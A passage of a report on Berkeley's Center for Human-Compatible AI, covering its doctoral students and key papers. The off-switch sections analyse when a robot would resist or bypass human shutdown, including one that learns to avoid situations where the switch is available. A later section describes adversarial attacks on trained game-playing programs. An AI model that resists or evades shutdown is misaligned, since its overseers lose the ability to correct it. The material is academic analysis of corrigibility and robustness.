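Joint research continued after the moves. In 2019, Griffiths and Russell published a paper with three colleagues on using psychological theories to help machines predict human decisions. Griffiths also co-authored a study that year with Carroll, Shah, Dragan and others on how AI systems can work better with people. Vael Gates, a doctoral student he advised, stayed connected with CHAI and finished at Berkeley in 2021.

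The moves seem to have deprived CHAI of a way to train new cognitive scientists, though it could still work with established ones. CHAI's pages list 12 doctoral students who started between 2019 and 2021, none with Griffiths or Lombrozo as adviser. Some of the 12 had studied cognitive science before they arrived, but they trained under computer scientists. Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, is an affiliate, but the pages don't show her advising a CHAI student in these years.

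If the nine investigators in 2020 were the eight founders and Lombrozo, only Russell, Abbeel and Dragan were still at Berkeley. The other six were split evenly among Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. The center could therefore take on far fewer doctoral students than its faculty list suggests. It made up for this partly by sharing students with professors outside CHAI. Russell co-advised all three students who started in fall 2021, each with another Berkeley professor: Anand Siththaranjan with Claire Tomlin, Hanlin Zhu with Jiantao Jiao, and Niklas Lauffer with Sanjit Seshia.

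### Who counted as a CHAI student?

Berkeley admitted the students and awarded their degrees, so CHAI had to decide for itself which students to count as its own. It was vague about this from the beginning. Its *Spotlights* page, from about 2017, described its examples as the work of Berkeley graduate students for whom the center held weekly research meetings.

Dorsa Sadigh's connection to CHAI was looser than most. She was a doctoral student in the lab of Shankar Sastry, a Berkeley engineering professor, and came to CHAI through a project with Dragan on bringing human behavior into her models. She finished in 2017, so she could have spent at most about a year with the center after it opened. Russell still put her first in a list of alumni, which he ordered by seniority and defined as students who had "received significant training from CHAI or CHAI PIs".

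To support this, Russell counted 33 of the 44 papers Sadigh had published since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals. The count shows that Sadigh and CHAI shared interests, but she wrote many of the papers after leaving Berkeley, so it is weak evidence of how much of her training came from the center. Her work with Dragan is better evidence. It would justify calling her a collaborator whom CHAI influenced, but not a product of its doctoral training.

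Hendrycks overlapped with CHAI at Berkeley for much longer. CHAI lists him simply as a former doctoral student, but his main advisers, Song and Steinhardt, were affiliates. None of his four papers in the 2022 report had a faculty investigator as a co-author, although Critch contributed to one. CHAI can reasonably count him if affiliates' students belong to the center, but not if only investigators' students do.

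CHAI's pages list 27 Berkeley doctoral students from August 2016 to the end of 2021, including Gunning, the three with no usable dates, and Sadigh. They list a faculty investigator as adviser to 19 of them. Another four, Gleave, Dennis, Shah and Milli, wrote several papers with Russell, Abbeel or Dragan and very probably had one of them as adviser. Counting only students whom an investigator advised therefore lowers the total from 27 to about 23.

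The remaining four are Sadigh, Hendrycks, Fisac and Thomas Krendl Gilbert. Fisac could fit either definition. Dragan and Griffiths guided his work on assistance games, but his doctorate was in control and robotics, and CHAI does not name his adviser. Gilbert's doctorate was in machine ethics and epistemology, and CHAI does not name his adviser either.

Under Russell's 2020 wording, the total could be much larger than 27. "Training from CHAI PIs" could cover every doctoral student of Abbeel and Dragan, who both ran their own labs, and every student of the investigators at Michigan and Cornell. Andreea Bobu, one of Dragan's doctoral students, was first author of a prize-winning paper that Russell listed among CHAI's outputs, but the people page does not include her among its students or alumni. She has a stronger claim to be counted under Russell's wording than Sadigh does.

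The definition matters most for the small group who had finished by the end of 2021. The people page lists seven: Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, Shah, Thanard Kurutach, Gates and Gilbert. The narrow definition leaves out Sadigh, Fisac and Gilbert. With only four people left, each person's career counts for 25 percent of the results instead of 14 percent.

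## Where did the doctoral students come from?

CHAI got its doctoral students by persuading people already at Berkeley to change subject and by taking on new students who arrived after the center opened. The difference matters for judging CHAI's influence, because something at Berkeley must have influenced the students who changed subject there, while those who arrived already committed to AI safety might have worked on it anywhere.

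The table lists the 27 students by start year. It draws on CHAI's people page, news items and progress reports, and on some students' own websites. "Unknown" means none of these sources gives the information. "New student" means the student started after the launch and the sources show no earlier link to the center.

| Student | Start | Earlier university and subject | Advisers | Route into CHAI |
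|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012 | Berkeley, electrical engineering and computer sciences | Unknown; worked in Shankar Sastry's lab | Project with Dragan |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013 | MIT, subject unknown | Russell, Dragan, Abbeel | Turned to safety during doctorate |
| Jaime Fisac | 2013 | Unknown | Unknown; Dragan and Griffiths guided some work | Russell's 2016 course |
| Rohin Shah | 2014 | Unknown | Ras Bodik, then Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | Moved from programming languages in 2017 |
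| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015 | University unknown; philosophy, sociology, political theory | Unknown | Unknown |
| Michael Dennis | 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | Moved from theoretical computer science |
| Daniel Filan | About 2016 | Unknown | Russell | Already studying AI safety in 2016 |
| Vael Gates | 2016 | Unknown | Griffiths | Joint projects with CHAI |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016 | MIT, mathematics and computer science | Abbeel, Russell | Unknown |
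| Adam Gleave | 2017 | Cambridge, computer science | Russell | New student |
| Smitha Milli | 2017 | Berkeley, electrical engineering and computer sciences | Unknown | Undergraduate research |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018 | Chicago, subject unknown | Song, Steinhardt | New student |
| Sam Toyer | 2018 | Australian National University, subject unknown | Russell | New student |
| Lawrence Chan | Unknown | Pennsylvania, computer science, logic and economics | Dragan, Russell | Unknown |
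| Scott Emmons | Unknown | Unknown | Russell | Unknown |
| Arnaud Fickinger | 2019 | École Polytechnique, applied mathematics and computer science | Russell | New student |
| Rachel Freedman | 2019 | Duke, artificial intelligence systems | Russell | New student |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019 | Unknown | Abbeel, Trevor Darrell | New student |
| Micah Carroll | 2020 | Berkeley, statistics | Dragan, Russell | Earlier research with CHAI |
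| Alyssa Li Dayan | 2020 | MIT, mathematics with computer science | Russell | New student |
| Alex Gunning | 2020 | Cambridge, mathematics | Russell or Dragan | New student |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | 2020 | Maryland, computer science and mathematics | Russell or Dragan | New student |
| Jessy Lin | 2020 | MIT, computer science and philosophy | Russell or Dragan | New student |
| Yuxi Liu | 2020 | Australian National University, mathematics and theoretical physics | Russell or Dragan | New student |
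| Niklas Lauffer | 2021 | Texas at Austin, computer science and mathematics | Russell, Sanjit Seshia | New student |
| Anand Siththaranjan | 2021 | Berkeley, subject unknown | Russell, Claire Tomlin | New student |
| Hanlin Zhu | 2021 | Tsinghua, computer science | Russell, Jiantao Jiao | New student |

Two of these sources confirm advisers missing from the people page. CHAI (2020) named Dragan, Abbeel and Russell as Shah's advisers when it announced his new job, and Gleave names Russell on his own site. Russell advised at least 15 of the 27, alone or with colleagues. Open Philanthropy had based much of its case for the center on him, and the center also depended on him for its supply of students.

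The sources give an earlier university for 19 students. Four had studied at Berkeley, four at MIT, two at Cambridge and two at the Australian National University, so four universities account for 12 of the 19. This concentration is unsurprising when admission depends on research experience, which undergraduates at such places have more chances to get. Six of the 19 came from universities outside the United States. Some of them probably owed the extra tuition for international students, but a student's earlier university is only a rough sign of that, since Carroll, who is originally from Italy, studied at Berkeley.

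### Students who changed subject at Berkeley

Rohin Shah made the largest change of field, leaving programming languages for CHAI in fall 2017. He had started his doctorate under Ras Bodik in 2014, and he finished it in 2020. Adam Gleave came to Berkeley as a new doctoral student in 2017 and finished in 2022 by his own account, or 2023 by CHAI's. In these two cases, at least, the center got a trained safety researcher two or three years sooner by persuading an existing student to switch fields than by training a new one.

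Shah thought making AI safe was important enough to change subjects, but he did not expect disaster. In an interview two years after the move, he gave AI systems a 90 percent chance of being safe without additional intervention (Bergal 2019, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*), though he may have thought differently in 2017. The remaining 10 percent would still be a large risk if it meant losing human control.

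Jaime Fisac changed focus more gradually. Much of his work in control and robotics was about keeping machines such as drones from hitting things. After the 2016 course drew him in, he came regularly to the center's seminar, according to Russell. Russell counted 12 of Fisac's 21 papers published since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals. Most of the others dealt with more traditional kinds of safety. The course seems to have widened Fisac's long-standing interest in safe machines to include what people want from them.

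Dylan Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley in 2013 from MIT, where he had done a master's degree with Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez. CHAI's early profile of him describes his research as having "taken a turn" toward AI safety at Berkeley. His first paper on assistance games predates the center, so CHAI as an organization could not have influenced that turn, though his advisers could have. He also worked with an undergraduate, Michael McDonald, on planning algorithms for a laundry robot, at first for an exhibit at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London.

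Michael Dennis worked in theoretical computer science before he joined the center. CHAI lists his doctoral field as "Artificial Intelligence and Computational Geometry". Computational geometry is the study of algorithms for geometric problems, so he probably did some of his theoretical work at Berkeley, but CHAI does not explain when or why he changed fields. With Dorsa Sadigh, who came to the center through her project with Dragan, the sources show five students moving toward CHAI's subject during their doctorates.

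The other four who had started by 2016 are harder to categorize. Daniel Filan was probably interested in AI safety when he arrived. In 2016 he worked with Marcus Hutter and two others on whether an advanced AI might rewrite its own code to give itself easier goals. CHAI could not have been his reason for applying to Berkeley, but he could have applied because of Russell, who had already co-chaired a workshop on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico in 2015.

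Vael Gates remained a cognitive scientist while working on CHAI's problems. Gates helped with a paper on assistance games that used a more realistic model of human behavior. In another project, Gates and colleagues asked people to settle conflicts between several parties' preferences, hoping to find a standard of fairness for comparing future AI systems. Gilbert's subject, machine ethics, was close to CHAI's from the start. Thanard Kurutach's thesis title, *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models*, suggests mainstream AI research. There is no account of how either Gilbert or Kurutach came to the center.

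### Were the first graduates there before the center?

Seven of these nine early students had finished by the end of 2021. They started between 2012 and 2016, and those who arrived in autumn 2016 had applied in late 2015. If Berkeley admitted all seven before CHAI launched in August 2016, none of them can have chosen it because of CHAI.

Some of the dates on CHAI's people page may be off by a year. That would make no difference for Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, Shah and Gilbert, who all started in 2015 or earlier. For Gates, a second source is CHAI's early profiles, which describe Gates as a second-year student and Smitha Milli as a first-year who had interned at OpenAI in summer 2017. If CHAI wrote the two profiles at about the same time, Gates started in 2016. The profiles may be from different years, because they also describe Hadfield-Menell as a fourth-year, which he would have been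 in 2016–17. If CHAI wrote Gates's profile that early, Gates started before 2016.

There is no such check on Kurutach's start date, and CHAI's page gives both 2020 and 2021 for the end of his doctorate. The inference is therefore probable for Kurutach and close to certain for the other six.

This limits what readers can learn from the careers of the early graduates. Berkeley would have admitted these people without the center, and most of them would presumably have earned doctorates in something. Four of the seven changed direction while they were there, so their later work is some evidence of whether such a change lasts, but not of whether CHAI could attract good applicants. Evidence of that has to come from the 16 students who started in 2017 or later, and probably also from Chan and Emmons. Chan was first author of a 2019 paper with Dragan and Hadfield-Menell. Emmons is very likely the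 "Scott" whom CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) lists as an intern's mentor. Nine of these 18 students arrived in 2020 or 2021 and had barely begun by the end of the period.

### Three courses

The three graduate courses, in spring 2016, fall 2018 and spring 2020, could reach only people already at Berkeley. Russell wrote that they had helped interest more students in CHAI's work, and named Milli, Fisac and Neel Alex. Alex studied computer science at Berkeley as an undergraduate and worked with Shah as an intern, but he is not among the 27 doctoral students. Fisac took the 2016 course. Milli began a doctorate in 2017 after doing research with the center, so the 2016 course is the only one early enough to have prompted Milli's interest.

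The evidence that courses brought in doctoral students is limited to two people and one course, which Russell and Dragan taught before the center existed. Two students is a good result for a single semester. Because the course predated the center, the best-documented source of students did not need Open Philanthropy's grant. Russell mentioned "others" without naming them, so the later courses may also have attracted some students. Those courses do seem to have helped students already at CHAI, because the ones who helped teach them consistently reported that designing and running a course improved their grasp of the field.

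### New applicants and the intake of 2020

In *Interested in AI Alignment?*, a post on his website, Andrew Critch urged people to apply to Berkeley for a doctorate or a postdoc, or to transfer there from another top university. He promised to help anyone who got into one of several programs find an adviser who would support alignment research, and to introduce them to other researchers. He used admission to Berkeley to decide whom to help.

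This was a sensible offer, since a newcomer might otherwise struggle to find a supervisor for such an unusual subject. But Critch could not create more places, and the sources do not name anyone who came because of the post.

As evidence that the center attracted applicants, Russell said that BAIR's admissions committee saw more and more of them mention CHAI. He did not say how many mentioned it, what share of all applicants they were, or how many got in. Applications in AI were rising anyway, so the number naming CHAI could have grown even if the center had become no more attractive. Mentioning it also took applicants little effort. The observation does show that people outside Berkeley had heard of CHAI, which did not exist in 2015, and thought its name might help them.

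The six students who started in fall 2020 are firmer evidence. The table shows two to four students starting each year from 2016 to 2019. Even if Chan and Emmons both started in 2019, that year's total would be only five, so Russell was right to call six a record. The number fell back to three in 2021, so the 2020 intake doesn't establish a trend.

In CHAI's announcement, only three of the six described interests close to the center's. Carroll wanted to reduce the harm that widespread use of AI does to society, Laidlaw wanted to study how machines learn human preferences, and Lin wanted to build machines that work alongside people. Liu listed mathematics, theoretical physics, philosophy and biology as well as AI. Dayan had done neuroscience research and then worked on self-driving cars in industry for a couple of years. Gunning's entry gives no research interests. It lists a first-class mathematics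 degree and four appearances for Australia at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he came first overall in 2014.

CHAI's professors seem to have been willing to take very able students and let them develop an interest in the subject over time. This suited a department that admitted students for their research ability, and it gave the center more candidates to choose from, but there was a risk that some of these students would leave for other topics.

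Two of the six also had outside fellowships. Laidlaw arrived with one from the NDSEG program, and Russell reported that Dayan had won one from the Hertz Foundation. Such fellowships reduced what CHAI had to pay from its grants, but it could hardly count on students winning them.

### Undergraduates and interns

CHAI could also train its own applicants. As a Berkeley undergraduate, Milli worked with Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell on how obedient a robot should be. Their paper went online on 28 May 2017, according to Timelines, a few months before Milli began the doctorate. Micah Carroll finished a statistics degree at Berkeley in 2019. His first-author study with Griffiths, Shah and Dragan appeared that year at NeurIPS, one of the most selective machine learning conferences. He became a doctoral student the following autumn.

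Both applied with the research record that top departments look for and references from professors who had seen them work. This is the clearest case of CHAI producing its own recruits, because the center gave them both a research subject and publications. Siththaranjan was also a Berkeley undergraduate, but the sources don't connect him with the center before 2021. Few people could take this route, since few of those who might want to work on AI safety were undergraduates at Berkeley.

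Internships offered a similar path to students elsewhere. CHAI said its eight interns of summer 2020 were developing research skills for graduate school and industry. The people page does not describe any of the 27 doctoral students as a former intern, but two of the four new students whom CHAI (2022) announced in August 2022, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, had been interns. Two more former interns started their doctorates in 2024: Julian Yocum and Michelle Li, who had interned in the same 2021 group as Jenner and then spent two years at Waymo, the self-driving car company. Because one to three years passed between internship and doctorate, a program that had nine interns in its first two years could not have supplied many doctoral students by 2021.

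### Effective altruism and the students' reasons

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, and many of them worry about AI. Several CHAI students and staff acted as "ambassadors" for people interested in AI safety at effective altruism conferences and for participants in MIRI workshops. Gleave volunteered with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. Filan spent considerable time teaching early-career researchers about machine learning, according to CHAI's *News* from September 2018.

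People already at the center did all of this outreach, and Russell did not name anyone who enrolled because of it. Steven Wang, a research engineer, is the only person on the people page who credits 80,000 Hours. He became interested in AI safety after reading its career guide.

Two of the doctoral students, Filan and Shah, have documented connections to effective altruism. CHAI's profile of Filan mentions his interest in it. Shah wrote that he used to run effective altruism groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington, and Bergal called him a prominent member of the community. It is unclear from these sources whether the movement led either student to AI safety or whether he came to the two separately. Rachel Freedman had a related background, having co-founded a society to discuss risks to human survival while visiting Oxford as an undergraduate. The society met at the Future of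 Humanity Institute.

Two of 27 is probably too low, because an academic profile is an unusual place to mention a social movement. Interns mentioned effective altruism more often. At least three of the 13 interns of 2021 did so in their profiles: Jenner; Rafael Albert, who had directed a local group; and Lauro Langosco di Langosco, who had helped organize one in Zurich. The movement may have supplied a larger share of CHAI's interns than of its doctoral students, at least before some of those interns went on to doctorates.

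The students left few accounts of why they chose this work, and fewer of why they chose Berkeley. Gleave came closest in an August 2019 interview. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he thought AI researchers were paying too little attention to building safe and reliable systems, and that several unsolved technical problems could turn up in AI systems without much warning. These reasons apply to safety work anywhere, and he gave them two years into his doctorate.

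Freedman's earlier work shows what attracted her to CHAI. She was already working on how to put human values into machines before she joined. At Duke, she designed her own degree around AI, with courses in neuroscience and philosophy. Her undergraduate thesis adapted an algorithm that matches kidney donors with patients so that it would reflect people's moral judgments. CHAI gave her training, colleagues and an adviser in a subject she already thought was important.

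### AI, with very little cognitive science

Nearly all of CHAI's doctoral students were in computer science, even though its founders included a psychologist. The sources list nine of the 27 under computer science or EECS, and another six under a field that belongs to the same department, such as AI or control and robotics. The sources give no department for ten more, but EECS professors advised all ten, so they were very probably in EECS too.

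The other two students were outside EECS. Gates did a doctorate in neuroscience under Griffiths, focusing on computational cognitive science. Gilbert did one in machine ethics and epistemology, the study of knowledge, after training in philosophy, sociology and political theory. "AI and cognitive science" describes the center's professors better than its students, because about 93 percent of the students were in EECS and only one was training as a cognitive scientist.

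The students' earlier education was a little more varied. Freedman had studied neuroscience, Dayan had done research in computational cognitive science, and Lin had worked at MIT with Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of human thinking. More students had studied mathematics (seven of the 16 whose earlier subjects appear in the table), usually together with computer science.

Much of this follows from who could supervise students. Most of CHAI's Berkeley investigators belonged to EECS, and Griffiths had left for Princeton. Critch's post had also invited applicants in mathematics, logic and statistics, but CHAI lists no doctoral students from those programs.

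## What did the students work on, and what skills did the work need?

CHAI's students worked on mathematical theory, models of how people behave, and experiments with machine learning systems. Four projects show the range of skills they could learn: the assistance game with its off-switch problem, a model of how people teach robots, a cooking game for people and AI, and a way to attack trained programs.

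### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to teach a machine what someone wants. The machine watches a person act, assumes the person is acting well, and works out which goals would explain the behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two problems with this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee for itself. Making coffee efficiently is also a poor way to teach the robot. A good teacher would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

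Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), was the first version of the assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, who always receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, θ (theta), which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. On every turn, both players see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H and a_R. The reward for that turn is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot then uses the human's action to update its probabilities. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

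The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the rules require neither. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But if the robot sees two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while if it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, for a total of 51 instead of 46.92. A robot that assumed people always choose what is best for them right then would misread this choice.

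Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a simulated robot on a grid with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. In one version, the simulated human went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there. In the other, it visited several valuable spots to show the robot where they were. The robot learned the preferences better from the second kind of demonstration on all three measures. An algorithm played the human, so the experiment tested the mathematics rather than how people really teach.

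Much of the work was on whether anyone could compute the best strategies. Computing them is usually extremely slow when two players know different things. In an assistance game, the players' knowledge differs only in θ, and the paper proved that this makes the problem exponentially easier, though it was still hard for anything but small games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made it exponentially easier again, with a method that also worked for people who are not perfectly rational. This kind of research required game theory, probability and the ability to write proofs, but not much data or computing power.

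### When would a machine let someone switch it off?

A robot fetching coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no interest in its own survival, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used an assistance game to find out when this reason disappears.

In their game, the robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. U can be negative, and the robot has only probabilities for its value. It has three options:

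- It can act immediately, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. A rational human will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

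E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

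The result is weaker if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is less than 2 once e is above 0.4, so the robot should then act without waiting. If the robot were certain that U was +10, waiting would be worth 10 − 10e, and any chance of a mistake would be a reason to ignore the human. Listening to a person who is sometimes wrong is worthwhile because the robot is uncertain. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be confident about where to go, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

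Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The result again depended on how the robot's uncertainty compared with the human's unreliability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) used a different model and similarly found that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

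Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Russell drew a similar lesson from Smitha Milli's paper on obedience, which found that a robot that always obeys does not perform best. He thought economic pressure for efficiency would therefore tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

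### What if the machine starts with the wrong assumptions?

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's initial probabilities are reasonable and that its programmers have written its reward function correctly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argued that an off switch is needed most when assumptions like these fail. MIRI supported his research.

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases and can gain at most 2 in the rest, which is not enough to make up for the loss.

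Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty robot is confident that shutting down would be a mistake. If the programmers force the robot to obey, the human can gain 0.9 on average. But this works only if the robot can't avoid situations where the switch is available, and in another of Carey's examples it learns to avoid them. He wanted a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could check thoroughly and that would still work if the rest of the system had serious errors.

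CHAI accepted the main point. Russell wrote in 2020 that the paper offered only a partial solution, because a machine with the wrong initial assumptions could become certain that it knew what people wanted and then resist shutdown. He still thought it had "taken a bite out of" the problem by making its assumptions clear. Elsewhere in the same report he said, without that qualification, that machines built on CHAI's principles "allow themselves to be switched off", but the mathematics supports only the qualified claim.

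*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the center, found another limit by studying what happens when the human and the machine know different things. Its co-authors include Russell and Scott Emmons, one of the 27 students. In the paper's example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which one the code was written for. Compatible code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system is worth −1, and new code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth −5.

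If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to approve the code only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant asks only about new code and simply runs old code, the average rises to 1.75. So it can be best for the machine to bypass a perfectly rational person, even though both want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less.

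*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard conditions for accepting correction in every setting of a broad class, including settings where a machine can tamper with its own reward. It proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. This is closer to Carey's approach than to CHAI's original one, because safety does not depend on the machine's estimate of what people want.

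The off-switch paper was still valuable training. It reduced a vague worry to a few lines of mathematics, so other researchers could find exactly where the argument failed.

### A model of how people teach

The first assistance games assumed a perfectly rational human who could agree on a strategy with the robot in advance. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced this assumption with a model from cognitive science. People who want to be understood often choose actions that make their goals clear, which the paper calls "pedagogic" behavior. A "pragmatic" listener expects this and considers why the person chose one action over another.

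This creates a regress, because the robot has to reason about a human who is reasoning about the robot, and so on. The paper avoids the regress by looking for two rules, one for the human and one for the robot, that fit each other. In the model, the human usually chooses actions with good results but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the result the team can expect after that action and β measures how rational the human is. Q depends partly on what the robot will learn from the action. The robot uses the same formula to update its probabilities for the human's goal, then chooses the action with the best expected result.

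They tested the model in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. The human waits instead of adding spinach. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't recognize the waiting as a hint. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup.

With four possible recipes and a fairly rational human (β = 5), the pair made the right meal 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the ordinary method. When the human was much less rational (β = 1), the success rates fell to 29 and 24 percent. The advantage therefore depended on the human's actions indicating the goal fairly reliably.

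The human was simulated and followed the same model that the robot assumed, so the 97 percent is close to a best case. The model draws on earlier experiments with human teachers and learners, but the paper does not show that people would behave this way with a robot. More than one consistent pair of rules can also exist. For example, a person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object, or the two players could settle on blue meaning red. Either rule works if both players use it, but the model does not determine which one they will choose.

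The project needed someone who could read the psychology literature and turn a theory of teaching into equations that a computer could solve. Its ten authors included the psychologist Tom Griffiths and experts in robotics and control. A student in an ordinary machine learning group would have had fewer chances to learn from such a mix.

### Cooking with real people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested their AI with people to find out whether a program that had learned to cooperate with copies of itself could also cooperate with a person.

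Training a program against itself had produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. The paper argued that cooperation is different because a partner's mistake hurts both players, whereas a program usually benefits from an opponent's mistake. In one example, a program chooses a path because it expects its partner to help it earn 8 points, but the partner makes the wrong move and they earn 1, the worst possible result.

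They built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Each of the five kitchens posed a different difficulty. One was so cramped that the cooks often got in each other's way, and in another neither cook could make a soup alone.

The researchers first recorded pairs of people playing, with 12 to 17 usable games for each kitchen. They split the recordings into two sets and trained a neural network on each to imitate the players. One network became the AI's training partner, and the other stood in for a human during testing, so that the AI was not tested with the partner it had trained with.

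The researchers compared three AIs. One had trained with an imitation human, one with copies of itself, and one with a varied population of AI players. The last two did very well with AI partners but much worse with the stand-in human. The AI trained with an imitation human did considerably better with the stand-in.

The researchers then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of the three kinds of AI. The AI trained with an imitation human had a higher average score than both of the others in three kitchens and about the same score as the better of them in the other two. Over all five kitchens, it did significantly better than the AI trained with itself (p = 0.01) and the one trained with a population (p < 0.01). In some cases, a person playing with this AI also scored significantly higher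 than two people playing together.

The advantage was smaller with people than in the simulations. The researchers suspected that people learned to work around a partner that didn't adapt, which the imitation player could not do. In one kitchen, the AI trained with itself usually acted as if everyone would move around the counter in the same direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The AI trained with an imitation human followed people more readily.

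The study supports the claim that some knowledge of human behavior helps, but it doesn't show that the model of people has to be good. In two kitchens the imitation player was a very poor model, and the AI had less of an advantage. The AI may also have benefited because its partner was less predictable, rather than because it was more human. The researchers thought this unlikely, since training with a varied population had not helped much, but acknowledged that training in a much wider range of situations might make up most of the difference.

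Researchers kept using the game in later work. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes it as widely used in research on cooperation between people and AI, and *CooT* (2025) used it in another study with human players. Researchers have also developed better AI partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in one of the original kitchens, and they scored higher on average with one of the four AI partners than with an expert human partner.

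Carroll and Rohin Shah's project required a wider range of practical skills than the theory papers did. The team had to design a game, build a website where people could play it, remove unusable recordings, train neural networks and analyze the results statistically. They also released their software, making it much easier for others to use the game.

### Attacking trained programs

Adam Gleave wrote a paper on adversarial policies with Michael Dennis, the engineer Cody Wild and three others. Their aim was to find failures in programs that learn by trial and error to control simulated bodies. These programs had trained against many versions of themselves, so they seemed likely to cope with almost any opponent.

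Gleave and his co-authors kept one of these programs fixed and trained a new one to beat it. The attacker could change what the other program observed only by moving its own simulated body. They tested this in several two-player contests, including one between a kicker and a goalkeeper. The attackers often won without playing well. In a contest where one player tries to run past another, the attacker fell down and waved its limbs, yet it stopped the runner more often than a normal opponent did. The runner did better when the researchers hid the attacker's position from it, which suggests that the strange movements were disrupting the runner's play.

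Russell thought the paper would encourage researchers to pay more attention to systems' worst-case performance, as engineers in control theory have long done. He also saw it as clear evidence for a common view at CHAI that AI systems can seem reliable and still have serious flaws. The experiment supports this for one kind of program in simulated games, but we can't infer from it how often other AI systems have similar flaws.

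Gleave later helped apply the same approach to Go, where an attacker beat a program stronger than any human player. Retraining the program on known attacks partly protected it against them, but researchers could still train new attackers that beat it.

This work gave students experience in stress-testing AI systems. It required a good understanding of how neural networks learn, enough engineering skill to run many experiments, and the patience to find out why a program had failed. Students could use the same skills on almost any AI system because the work, unlike the off-switch paper, did not depend on CHAI's theory of uncertain preferences.

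### Working with limited computing power

On CHAI's budget, students could not train systems as large as those at large companies. In the *Overcooked* study, Carroll and colleagues worked with less by using a simplified game and small neural networks, and by training a separate AI for each kitchen. Even so, a planning method that calculated nearly perfect moves was too slow for three of the five kitchens.

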